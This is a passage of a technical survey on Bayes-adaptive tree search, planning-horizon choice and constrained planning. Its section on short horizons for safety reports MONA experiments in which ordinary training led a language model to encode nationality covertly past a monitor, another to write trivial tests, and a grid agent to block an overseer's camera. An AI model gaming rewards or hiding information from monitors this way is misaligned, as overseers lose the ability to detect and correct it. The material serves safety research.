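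BAMCP saves further time by lazy sampling, which draws only the transition probabilities that a simulation uses. This made it 35 times faster than the naive approach on a maze with 264 states.

Guez and colleagues prove that the estimated value at the root converges to within ε/(1 − γ) of the Bayes-optimal value, where ε is the size below which the search ignores discounted rewards. They show that BAMCP's simulations have the same distribution as those of UCT in the BAMDP, and then apply UCT's convergence theorem. They also state that the bias falls as log n / n, but this rate relies on the flawed step in that theorem's proof. They give no finite-budget bound, and cite Coquelin and Munos's work on problems that mislead UCT for a long time. The theorem also suggests an exploration constant above Rmax/(1 − γ), which is 20 for a largest reward of 1 and γ = 0.95, but the main experiments used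 3.

BAMCP can converge slowly even with two arms. In one test, the safe arm gives a reward of 0.5 and the uncertain arm has a record equivalent to 17 successes and 19 failures. The uncertain arm's expected reward is 0.47, yet with γ = 0.95 the Bayes-optimal choice is to pull it. The two choices differ by less than 0.005 out of a total value of about 10, so a wrong choice loses very little, but BAMCP needs many simulations to tell them apart.

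### Results on unknown mazes and grids

The main experiments compared BAMCP with earlier Bayesian methods. BFS3 searches over beliefs with upper and lower bounds. SBOSS draws several MDPs and combines them optimistically, and BEB plans in the average MDP with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The table gives each method's total reward at its best settings, with planning limited to between 0.25 and 1.5 seconds per step.

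| Problem | BAMCP | BFS3 | SBOSS | BEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double loop, 9 states | 387.6 | 382.2 | 371.5 | 386 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 72.9 | 66 | 59.3 | 67.5 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 32.7 | 10.4 | 21.8 | 10 |
| Maze, 264 states | 965.2 | 240.9 | 671.3 | 184.6 |

The differences are small on the easy problems and large on the maze, where the agent must collect flags before receiving any reward. BAMCP used the same exploration constant on every problem, while the others came close to its performance only with settings tuned to each problem.

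Guez and colleagues also tried an infinite grid in which each row and column has its own unknown tendency to contain rewards, so a reward in one cell is evidence about its whole row and column. BAMCP collected more reward with more planning time, and less when the row and column parameters in its prior were swapped. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, 2014) later combined this kind of search with more flexible models. On a task built from real data about mushrooms, the combination did better than Thompson sampling, which draws one model from the posterior and acts as if that model were true.

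### Hidden states and POMCP

Root sampling came from an algorithm for partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), a related problem in which the planner knows the rules but cannot observe the state directly. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced this algorithm, POMCP, which begins each simulation from a state drawn from the current belief and stores its averages by history. POMCP represents the belief as a collection of sampled states, called particles. After a real action and observation, it simulates the same action from these particles and keeps the resulting states whose simulated observations match the real one.

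POMCP converges to the optimal value if the belief is exactly right. Finitely many particles only approximate the belief, and after a long history there may be no particle left that resembles the true state. Silver and Veness reduced this problem by adding slightly altered particles.

In a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states, where the player sees only nearby parts of the maze, POMCP averaged 260 points without special knowledge of the game, compared with 130 for rollouts without a tree. In Battleship, with about 10¹⁸ possible states, it sank all the ships more than 50 moves sooner than random play, but the tree added little to simple rollouts. The differences between moves in this game were small, and the outcomes varied widely.

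A BAMDP is a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is the set of transition probabilities. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Katt, Oliehoek and Amato, 2017) extended the search to problems where both the state and the rules are unknown. The tree then branches on more possible observations. *Bayesian Optimized Monte Carlo Planning* (2020) describes how large numbers of actions and observations leave POMCP with shallow trees and poor value estimates.

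### BFS3 and a bound on the number of mistakes

Sparse sampling can also search over beliefs because its running time does not depend on the number of states, though it still grows exponentially with depth. BFS3, by Asmuth and Littman, reduces the computation by keeping an upper and a lower bound on the value of each hyperstate. It follows the action with the highest upper bound and then the sampled outcome with the widest gap between its bounds.

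With A actions, C samples per action, depth d and t simulated trajectories per value estimate, one decision takes at most t × d × A² × C² calls. For four actions, five samples, depth 15 and 500 trajectories, the limit is 3 million calls. In the worst case, t must equal the number of action sequences, A^d, which is about a billion in this example.

Asmuth and Littman prove that, with high probability, BFS3 acts nearly Bayes-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps. The proof limits how often the planner's beliefs can change. If N observations of a state and action are enough to predict what happens next, the planner can ignore further observations of that pair. With S states and A actions, its beliefs can therefore change at most N × S × A times. Any badly wrong value estimate is too high, and acting on it leads the planner towards something it has yet to learn. The survey *Bayesian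 Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives Asmuth's formal version, in which the number of suboptimal actions grows roughly as the square of the number of states.

This is a finite bound on mistakes, but it assumes that the chosen t and C would be enough to plan well if the true MDP were known. Asmuth and Littman call this assumption "theoretically dubious but practically reasonable". The bound also limits only the number of suboptimal steps, not how much harm each one can do.

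More computation helped BFS3 in Wumpus World, a small cave with hidden pits and a monster. Its average reward rose from 0.267 with 500 trajectories to 0.358 with 1,000 and 0.499 with 5,000. A simpler method with a tuned exploration bonus scored 0.508.

When they run out of time, BFS3 tends to explore too much and BAMCP too little. BFS3's upper bounds are still too high at that point. On the maze in the table above, they stay high until the search has covered every path of the solution's length, even if one simulation has already found the reward. BAMCP averages the returns from its simulations, which favours paths known to be good and can undervalue actions taken to gain information.

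### MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) applies search over beliefs to an agent that starts without even a list of states. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces AIXI's class of all computable environments with prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit of experience from a limited number of recent bits. Context tree weighting averages over all such trees up to depth D in time proportional to D, although the number of trees is doubly exponential in D. The agent plans by running a version of UCT on histories.

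The table shows what near-optimal play required on some of the test problems. A cycle is one action followed by one observation and reward, and the horizon listed is the one used during learning.

| Problem | Horizon | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 8 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
| Extended Tiger | 4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s |
| Noughts and crosses | 9 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
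| Kuhn poker | 2 | 5 million | 250 | 0.1 s |

In Extended Tiger, one door hides gold and the other a tiger. The agent can listen for the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only after standing up. Tree search earned an average reward of 3.97 per cycle. A planner that used the same number of simulations but built no tree below the first action averaged −0.97, close to the −1 an agent would get by listening forever. The two planners did about equally well on most of the other problems. On a partially observable Pac-Man with 10⁶⁰ states, the agent learned to find food and flee from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

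These successes depended on a lot of random exploration. Veness and colleagues explain that their search selects an exploratory action only if the benefit arrives within its horizon, which was between 2 and 12 steps. Searching far enough for full Bayesian exploration was computationally intractable, so while learning, the agent took random actions with a probability that started between 0.9 and 0.9999 and slowly declined. With their settings for the simpler Tiger problem, the agent still took 36 percent of its actions at random after 10,000 cycles.

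### Too few questions

Even with a long horizon, search can undervalue exploration if its tree is small. The earlier example of the safe arm and the new arm shows this when the horizon is unlimited and rollouts choose between the arms at random. While the tree contains only the first action, trying the new arm scores 3.35 and pulling the safe arm scores 3.65. The difference of 0.3 is just the difference in immediate reward. The information gained from the trial has no value in these simulations, because the rollout is as likely to pull a bad arm afterward as a good one. Trying the new arm scores higher only when the tree also contains at least four later decisions and the search has learned to make them well.

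Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, studied a setting where the agent receives a reward for every action but sees it only if it pays a fee, for example for a person to evaluate the result. One of their examples is a medical trial in which doctors charge £5,000 to assess each patient. Thompson sampling and optimistic planning, two common exploration methods, never pay the fee because they both pick an action that would be best in some fully known MDP, where there is no reason to buy information.

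BAMCP converges to the Bayes-optimal policy here, but in practice it "queries far too little". Schulze and Evans describe a vicious circle in which BAMCP's rollout policy learns from real rewards, but the agent sees those rewards only if it queries, which carries a penalty. The agent queries only if simulated queries lead to higher returns, and they don't while the rollouts fail to use the rewards those queries reveal.

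Schulze and Evans's version, BAMCP++, lets the rollout policy learn from rewards within each simulation, so a simulated answer can improve the simulated actions that follow. It also runs several rollouts from a leaf before expanding the tree there, because a single noisy result can make a useful question look worthless. BAMCP++ was near-optimal on small problems, and on larger random MDPs it beat methods that use hand-designed rules for asking questions. However, its rollouts are slower, and Schulze and Evans found obstacles to scaling it further.

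The same weakness affects safety arguments that rely on an agent asking a human when it is unsure what people want. The usual reasoning is that the agent will ask whenever the answer is worth more than the interruption. Suppose asking whether a person prefers a new way of doing a routine task reduces the agent's reward by 0.3, and the answer adds 0.1 at each step, starting immediately. At γ = 0.9, the answer is worth 1 in total, so a Bayes-optimal agent asks. A planner that looks three steps ahead counts only 0.27 of that value, so it doesn't ask, even if its beliefs and goal are exactly as the argument requires.

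A shallow search is more likely to undervalue questions whose benefit is spread over many later decisions, such as what a person values in general, than questions about immediate dangers. If the next action might break something valuable and the loss would appear at once, even a shallow search can find that asking is worthwhile, provided that its tree includes acting differently on each answer. A designer can require the agent to ask in certain cases, but the safety argument then depends on the designer choosing those cases well, not on the agent's estimate of an answer's value.

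### Recent work

The review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) lists BAMCP among several ways to approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour, including exploration bonuses and planners that look only a short way ahead. BAMCP is still a standard starting point. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, adapt it to tasks written in a formal language, such as "reach the goal and never enter this area". Their planner tracks progress on the task as part of the state and stops a simulation once success is impossible. It clearly outperformed ordinary BAMCP on such tasks, and using the learned model also reduced rule violations during training. POMCP is also still widely used, according to *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026).

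BAMCP does poorly when random rollouts rarely find a reward. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested it on a grid with unknown walls, where its paths were about twice as long as those of D*, a classic route planner. D* treats every unseen cell as free and replans when it meets a wall. BAMCP's random rollouts of about 120 steps failed to reach the goal, so they gave the search little guidance. BAMCP's prior also treated each transition as independent, so it could not represent how walls are connected.

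Other recent methods keep the Bayes-adaptive formulation but approximate its solution differently. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025) plans with a learned posterior over environments when the agent has only a fixed set of past data, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds rewards that depend on the agent's beliefs. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) applies the formulation to training a language model by reinforcement learning. The unknowns are the model's chances of solving each training question, and the planner decides which questions get more attempts. It starts each round of training with a uniform prior for every question, because the model's abilities change as it learns.

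## Why a shorter horizon can help when the model is wrong

Bayes-adaptive planners track their uncertainty about the environment. Certainty equivalence, a very common method that requires less computation, estimates one model from the data and plans as if that model were correct. The guarantees for sparse sampling, UCT and optimistic planning then apply only to performance in the estimated model, so a deeper search can find a plan that performs better in that model but worse in the real environment.

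Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* why it can help to plan with a discount factor γ that is lower than the problem's own, γ_eval. The planning discount γ is a setting of the planner, while the evaluation discount γ_eval determines a policy's true value.

### A bound with two costs

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, and that the planner knows the rewards but has to estimate the transitions. It has n samples of the next state for each of |A| actions in each of |S| states. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the planner's policy loses at most the sum of two costs:

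Shortsightedness = Rmax × (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ))

Estimation error = (2Rmax / (1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2|S||A||Π_γ| / δ) / 2n)

Here |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at the planning discount γ. Planning with γ below γ_eval loses some value even with a perfect model, and this loss falls to zero as γ rises to γ_eval. Estimation error grows with γ and shrinks as the planner gets more data.

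The table gives the bound for ten states, two actions, γ_eval = 0.99, Rmax = 1 and δ = 0.05. No policy can lose more than 100 in this problem. The calculation uses one candidate policy at γ = 0 and all 1,024 policies in the other rows.

| Planning discount γ | Shortsightedness alone | Bound, n = 20 | Bound, n = 10,000 | Bound, n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 103 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
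| 0.9 | 90 | 207 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 11,700 | 522 | 52 |

The bound is lowest at γ = 0 with 20 samples, near 0.9 with 10,000, and close to 0.99 with a million. If the number of candidate policies is fixed, the best value of 1/(1 − γ) grows as √n until γ reaches γ_eval.

The bound therefore explains why an intermediate discount can be best, but it does not predict the size of the effect. At γ = 0.9, it allows a loss of 90 out of a possible 100 from shortsightedness alone, but Jiang and colleagues measured losses below about 5 on problems of this size. The bound is loose because it must hold even when nearly all the reward comes late. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari look for properties of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from shortsightedness when the model is accurate.

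*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) plots the same bound for random ten-state problems. It reports that the bound is lowest at γ = 0 with fewer than 50,000 samples and at the full discount with more than 900,000. The formula agrees with the 900,000 figure but not the 50,000 one, since with 500 samples the bound is already lowest at an intermediate discount.

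### Fewer candidate policies, less overfitting

Jiang and colleagues count the candidate policies by fixing the rewards and letting the transitions vary. A policy belongs to Π_γ if some transition probabilities would make it optimal at discount γ. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so Π_0 contains only one policy, barring ties.

For γ close enough to 1, at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies qualify, which is 256 of the 1,024 in the ten-state problem. This is because two states can loop back to themselves forever, one with the highest reward in the problem and the other with a lower one. For any choice of actions in the remaining states, those actions can lead to the better loop and all others to the worse one. With a long enough horizon, the difference between the loops outweighs any immediate reward, so the chosen actions are optimal.

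Raising the discount never removes a policy from the set. For example, if a policy is optimal at a discount of 0.9 in some environment, it is also optimal at 0.99 in a slowed version of that environment, which stays in the same state with probability 10/11 at each step. Every policy is worth exactly ten times as much in the slowed environment at 0.99 as in the original at 0.9, so the ranking of the policies is the same.

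The same problem occurs when a statistician fits a curve to a few data points. If the choice of curves is too wide, the best-fitting one follows the noise. A planner chooses the policy with the highest value in its estimated model, and each of those values contains a random error. If the errors were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, the largest of 10 would average about 8, and the largest of 1,000 about 16. With more candidates, the planner is more likely to choose a policy because its value was overestimated. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each policy, state and action, then adds up the failure probabilities, which is why the logarithm of |Π_γ| appears.

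### The best discount rises with the data

Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, where each action could lead to five of the states. The evaluation discount was 0.99. For each problem they generated 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 trajectories of ten random actions each. They then planned exactly in the estimated model, so limited computation could not explain the results.

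As the planning discount rose, the policy kept improving in the estimated model, but in the true environment it improved and then got worse. The best discount rose with the amount of data in almost every problem, but with 50 trajectories its average across all problems was still below 0.65.

A shorter horizon can also help when the simulator is correct but the search is small, because a few sampled futures amount to an inaccurate model. Jiang and colleagues ran UCT on RockSample, a benchmark in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, with depth limits of up to 20 steps. An intermediate depth gave the highest reward at 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulations, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

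The best discount isn't known in advance, but cross-validation can help choose it. In the three-fold version, the program plans on two thirds of the data and evaluates the policy in a model built from the remaining third. On the random problems, this came close to the best fixed discount at every data size. It can mislead when the evaluation set is small, because a model built from few samples shows too little randomness. In *POMRL* (2022), giving more weight to a correct prior over the transitions raised the best planning discount, as more data does.

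### What a lower discount does to the estimates

Statisticians use the term regularization for methods that prevent overfitting by penalizing extreme or complicated solutions. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a lower discount is exactly such a penalty in temporal-difference learning. This method moves the estimated value of each state towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Apart from a rescaling of the rewards and the step size, lowering the discount from γ_eval to γ is the same as keeping γ_eval and adding the penalty

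λ × V(s)², with λ = (γ_eval − γ) / 2γ

For γ_eval = 0.99, λ is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.49 at γ = 0.5. The penalty pulls large value estimates towards zero. In tests on small grids, the penalty helped most when data were scarce and spread evenly over the states. It also helped more when the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid, so a short record represented the whole grid poorly.

The penalty applies each time a state appears in the data, so rarely visited states are penalized less. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues identified a related problem for planners that estimate a model in *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (2023), and extended the analysis in *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (2024). Planning with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.99 gives the same policy as planning at 0.99 in an altered model, where each step has a 1 in 11 chance of a jump to a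 state drawn from one fixed distribution, whatever the current state and action. The jump adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it does not affect which action is best.

In Bayesian terms, the jumps are like imaginary observations, with one added for every ten real ones. An action observed 1,000 times in a state gets 100 imaginary observations, and an action observed 10 times gets one. The action observed less often should get more of them, because its estimate is less reliable. In three small test environments, Rathnam and colleagues found that giving every state and action the same number of imaginary observations did at least as well as lowering the discount. They also derived a formula that sets the correction separately for each state and action. On a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, the formula came close to the lowest loss without tuning, while a badly chosen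 discount led to a much larger loss.

Other restrictions on the planner can replace a lower discount. Arumugam and colleagues prove that for any restricted set of policies, the loss is at most the value lost by excluding the best policy plus twice the largest value error among the policies that remain. In the first of two such restrictions they tried, the planner computes its plan as if it will sometimes act at random, which makes it harder to tailor the plan to errors in the model. An intermediate amount of randomness worked best on random ten-state problems, and the results were almost a mirror image of those for the discount.

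Their other restriction was a smaller policy network, which they tested on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Larger networks kept scoring better in the learned model, but beyond about 250 hidden units they scored worse in the actual environment.

### What extra search buys with a learned model

Errors can also build up along a simulated path. If a model predicts each step correctly 95 percent of the time, a five-step prediction has a 77 percent chance of being correct throughout, and a twenty-step prediction has a 36 percent chance.

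Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured what search contributes to MuZero, which plans with a learned model. They tested it on eight tasks, including video games, simulated robots, the puzzle game Sokoban and 9 × 9 Go. Limiting the tree to two steps during training made little difference on most tasks, and performance was still reasonable in Sokoban and Go. More simulations during training generally helped, but an excessive number reduced performance on many tasks.

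After training, full MuZero scored 7.4 percentage points higher than agents that did not search. Most of these agents had trained with 10 to 50 simulations per move. Raising the number to 625 at test time brought the median score 4.7 points below the baseline, possibly because model errors accumulated. The extra simulations helped slightly in Sokoban and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, but hurt in a simplified Pac-Man. Search at test time was important in Go.

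A perfect model did not remove the problem. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator, extra simulations raised the median score by only about 2 points. On unfamiliar Pac-Man mazes, performance began to fall at 125 simulations with the learned model and at 3,125 with the simulator. The remaining errors came from the value network and the prior policy. Breadth-first search, which ignores the prior, performed far worse than no search even with the true simulator, probably because the value network was least accurate for actions the agent rarely took.

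More recent learned models show a similar limit. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best planning horizon on four control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, planning took three to five times as long as at the normal setting, yet performance on three of the tasks was 9 to 86 percent lower. Better one-step predictions also don't guarantee better plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a model on a navigation task, and the one with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst for long-horizon planning. The versions also differed in how much past information they used, so accuracy may not be the cause.

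A single horizon may be too long in some states and too short in others. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to estimate the accumulated model error around each state and to plan further ahead where that error was small. The agent learned more efficiently than the methods they compared it with.

### The safety case for short horizons

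Some safety researchers also favour short horizons, but for a different reason: the reward may be wrong even if the model is right. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, are concerned with multi-step reward hacking, where several actions together earn a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains an agent to choose the action with the highest value of

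immediate reward + approval

Approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing what follows. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself.

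In one experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on them using only the rewritten text. The data rewarded decisions based on nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, which a monitor did not detect. With MONA, the model did not learn to do this, and its score was close to the best possible without using nationality. In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training led it to write trivial tests, while training with MONA earned less measured reward but produced better programs.

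A third experiment varied the horizon. An agent on a grid is meant to push one block into a hole, but it can get more reward by blocking a camera with another block and then pushing both into the hole. Farquhar and colleagues computed the agent's policy by exact planning, so estimation error did not affect the results. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

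In both the statistical and the safety argument, looking further ahead can raise the score a planner optimizes while making the real result worse. More data reduce the estimation error behind the statistical argument, so the best planning discount rises towards γ_eval as the model improves. But more data about transitions do not correct the faulty reward behind the safety argument, and a more accurate model can make it easier to find a long sequence of actions that exploits that reward.

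Suppose honest work yields a reward of 1 now and a hack yields 3 after ten steps. A planner that models both rewards correctly chooses the hack at any discount factor above about 0.896. Cross-validation could push the discount factor past this point as data accumulate, because it scores policies with the same faulty reward. Farquhar and colleagues likewise distinguish overfitting from reward hacking, which can occur even when an agent generalizes perfectly.

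A short horizon also has drawbacks for safety. Without overseer approval, a fully myopic agent ignores delayed harm as well as delayed reward. MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, and hacking returned in the loan experiment when the approval depended on simulated outcomes. MONA also excludes good plans that the overseer cannot recognize as good, such as AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which at first looked like a mistake to top players. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they considered better monitoring sufficient.

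Lowering the discount is also a weaker safeguard than a fixed cutoff. At γ = 0.9, a reward 20 steps away keeps 12 percent of its weight, so a large enough payoff can still decide the agent's choice. Farquhar and colleagues describe an intermediate version of MONA that counts rewards within a fixed window of steps and ignores everything later except through approval. If the window is longer than one step, later rewards can still affect training indirectly by changing how the agent acts within it.

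## Constraints and risk when only finitely many futures are simulated

Even with the right reward and an accurate simulator, a planner can choose a dangerous action because it has simulated too few futures. Suppose an action leads to disaster with probability 0.001. The chance that 800 independent simulations of the action all miss the disaster is 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 45 percent, and in that case the planner estimates the risk as zero.

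Tree search makes this worse because it divides its simulations among several actions. If an action gets only 80 simulations, there is a 92 percent chance that none shows a disaster. If ten equally dangerous actions get 80 simulations each, at least one will almost certainly look safe, and the search will tend to favour it. Even 800 disaster-free simulations of a single action rule out only disaster probabilities above 0.37 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out probabilities above one in a million takes about 3 million disaster-free simulations.

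### Four ways to limit danger

A constrained MDP gives each transition a cost as well as a reward. The planner maximizes its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit. A chance constraint instead limits the probability of a bad event, such as a total cost above 100.

The other two measures give extra weight to bad outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a chosen fraction of the worst cases, such as the worst 5 percent. The entropic risk of a random cost Z is

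(1/β) × ln E[exp(βZ)]

where β is a positive number that sets the degree of risk aversion. This is close to the average cost when β is small, and it approaches the worst possible cost as β grows.

Suppose a plan's cost is 0 with probability 0.95, 10 with probability 0.049 and 1,000 with probability 0.001. Its CVaR for the worst 5 percent is (0.049 × 10 + 0.001 × 1,000) / 0.05 = 29.8. The last column of the table gives the estimates from a sample that misses the 1,000 outcome but otherwise has the right proportions.

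| Measure | True value | Estimate without the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1.49 | 0.49 |
| Probability of a cost above 100 | 0.1% | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 29.8 | 9.8 |
| Entropic risk, β = 0.01 | 314 | 0.51 |

The entropic measure is the most sensitive to the disaster, so its estimate is also the most misleading when the disaster is missing from the sample. A more cautious objective needs more simulations to estimate, and it does not protect against outcomes the search has never sampled.

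### A price on cost

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced CC-POMCP, a version of POMCP with cost constraints. It turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one by subtracting a penalty λ, a Lagrange multiplier, from the reward for each unit of cost. Each simulation chooses actions by their estimated reward minus λ times their estimated cost, plus the usual exploration bonus. The program then raises λ if the estimated cost of the best root action is above the limit and lowers it if that cost is below the limit.

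Suppose a risky action has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, a safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and the limit on expected cost is 0.3. Each action's score is its reward minus λ times its cost. When λ is below 10, the risky action scores higher, but its cost exceeds the limit, so λ rises. When λ is above 10, the safe action scores higher and λ falls. At 10 the two actions tie, and the best policy takes the risky one 30 percent of the time. Optimal policies for constrained problems often must randomize, so CC-POMCP solves a small linear program to find the right mixture of nearly tied actions.

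The convergence theorem is only asymptotic. It guarantees that λ eventually moves in the right direction unless the expected cost is already very close to the cost limit. The theorem assumes the log t / t error rate from the original UCT analysis, whose proof has a gap. It also assumes that the program resets its search tree after each update of λ, which the algorithm as listed does not do.

In tests on the video game Pong, Lee and colleagues assigned a cost to moving the paddle away from the centre. With cost limits of 100 and 50, the average costs were 99.9 and 49.9, and the agent still won easily. With a limit of 20, the agent lost by an average score of 20.1 to 2.2. Its average cost was 25.4, which exceeded the limit even though a paddle that stays in the centre incurs no cost.

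A separate flaw affects how the planner updates its remaining cost limit after each real action. In *Threshold UCT*, Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024) give an example with an expected-cost limit of 0.5. The first action leads to one of two states with equal probability. One state has an unavoidable cost of 1, which contributes ½ × 1 = 0.5 to the expected cost and uses up the whole limit, so the planner must incur no cost in the other state. But CC-POMCP keeps the limit at 0.5 in both states and incurs a cost of 0.5 in the second, which brings the expected total to 0.75. More simulations do not help, because the update rule is wrong.

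Using a single λ for the whole tree can also keep the search away from the best sequence of actions when later decisions need a different value of λ. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) describes this problem and proposes a separate λ for each node.

### Passing the limit down the tree

Threshold UCT, a planner proposed by Kurečka and colleagues, stores a curve at each node that gives the highest estimated reward for each level of expected cost, instead of relying on a single penalty weight for cost.

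1. The program backs up the curves from the leaves to the root, combining them over actions and next states.
2. It finds the two corner points of the root's curve with costs just below and just above the limit, and mixes their actions. With costs of 0.2 and 0.6 and a limit of 0.3, it takes the costlier action a quarter of the time.
3. After seeing the outcome, it sets a new limit for the state it has reached. The new limits for all possible outcomes must average out to no more than the old one. In the example above, they are 1 for the costly state and 0 for the other.

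Kurečka and colleagues prove that, for any ε above 0, some number of simulations per decision keeps the expected cost at most ε above the limit, if some policy can meet the limit. The theorem doesn't specify this number. With few simulations, the planner tends to be optimistic because it adds a zero-cost, zero-reward point to every new leaf's curve, in case the first rollout missed a safe continuation.

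The tests used grids with traps and a model of Manhattan traffic, with 300 runs for each configuration. RAMCP, the third planner in the table, comes from *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018). It searches for reward alone and applies the constraint only afterwards, by solving a constrained problem on the sampled tree. The table gives the share of configurations whose average cost stayed within the limit at the longest search time tested.

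| Task | Threshold UCT | CC-POMCP | RAMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grids, fatal traps | 78% | 59% | 69% |
| Large grids, fatal traps | 76% | 77% | 40% |
| Large grids, non-fatal traps | 81% | 91% | 52% |
| Manhattan | 75% | 94% | 25% |

In Manhattan, CC-POMCP met the limit most often because it refused almost every job, while Threshold UCT earned up to ten times as much reward. Threshold UCT is designed to use its whole allowance, so random variation can push a measured average slightly over the limit. Under a looser test that allows an excess of 0.05, it passed in 87 to 100 percent of configurations on every task. More search did not always make it safer, and on the large grids with non-fatal traps, the share of configurations in which it met the exact limit fell from 86 to 81 percent when it had five times as long to search.

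### A safety critic trained beforehand

A planner can also learn which actions are unsafe before deployment, when it has more time. In *C-MCTS*, Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023) train several neural networks on a detailed simulator to predict the future cost of each action. They vary λ while collecting the training data so that it includes safe and unsafe behaviour near the cost limit. During deployment, the search discards an action if its predicted cost plus the cost already incurred on the path exceeds the limit.

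This reduces the search needed for each decision. On one version of the RockSample benchmark, C-MCTS earned a reward of 11.0 with 1,024 simulations, while CC-POMCP earned 9.8 with about a million. These counts exclude the simulations used in training. In another test, the planning simulator ignored a wind that could blow the agent into unsafe squares. The critic had trained on a simulator that included the wind at a slightly wrong strength, and the agent never entered an unsafe square.

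However, when the critic's networks disagree, the search ignores the critic and keeps the action. Disagreement usually means the situation was rare in training, so the actions that go unchecked are those with the least training data. When Parthasarathy and colleagues set a strict threshold for agreement, the search ignored most predictions and the average cost exceeded the limit. A looser threshold brought the average back below the limit, though some episodes still exceeded it.

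They sketch an argument that repeated training eventually removes every underestimate that leads to a violation. They do not say how many rounds this takes, and a network can begin to underestimate one state while learning to correct its estimate for another. More search at deployment can't correct the critic's errors. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) uses a similar idea for chance constraints, with a network that estimates the probability of failure, so its safety also depends on that network's accuracy.

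### Shields

A shield removes unsafe actions before the search begins. To build one, a designer starts with all non-failure states and repeatedly deletes any state in which every action might lead to a failure or a deleted state. In the states that remain, the shield allows only actions that cannot lead outside this set.

If a robot uses one unit of charge per move, a shield can allow only moves that leave enough charge to get back to the charger. The robot never runs out of power before reaching the charger, even if its planner has time for only one simulation or chooses at random. This is the only design described here that enforces its constraint in every run and at every budget.

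The shield is built from a list of possible outcomes without their probabilities, so it treats a disaster with probability 0.001 like any other. Its guarantee fails if the designer leaves out a possible outcome. If every action carries some small risk, a strict shield blocks them all, and a more permissive one needs reliable probabilities. Large problems also have too many states to examine, so the designer has to use a simplified model, such as one that tracks only charge and distance. Parthasarathy and colleagues mention earlier systems, including some for driving, that relied on expert knowledge to decide which actions were safe.

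The search's own cost estimates are a poor substitute for this analysis. As a baseline, Lee and colleagues had POMCP block any action whose current estimated cost exceeded the limit. On RockSample, early simulations produced such high estimates that every action was blocked, and the program then chose at random. Its average cost on one version of RockSample was 13.9 against a limit of 1, compared with 0.56 for CC-POMCP.

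### A finite-sample guarantee for tail risk

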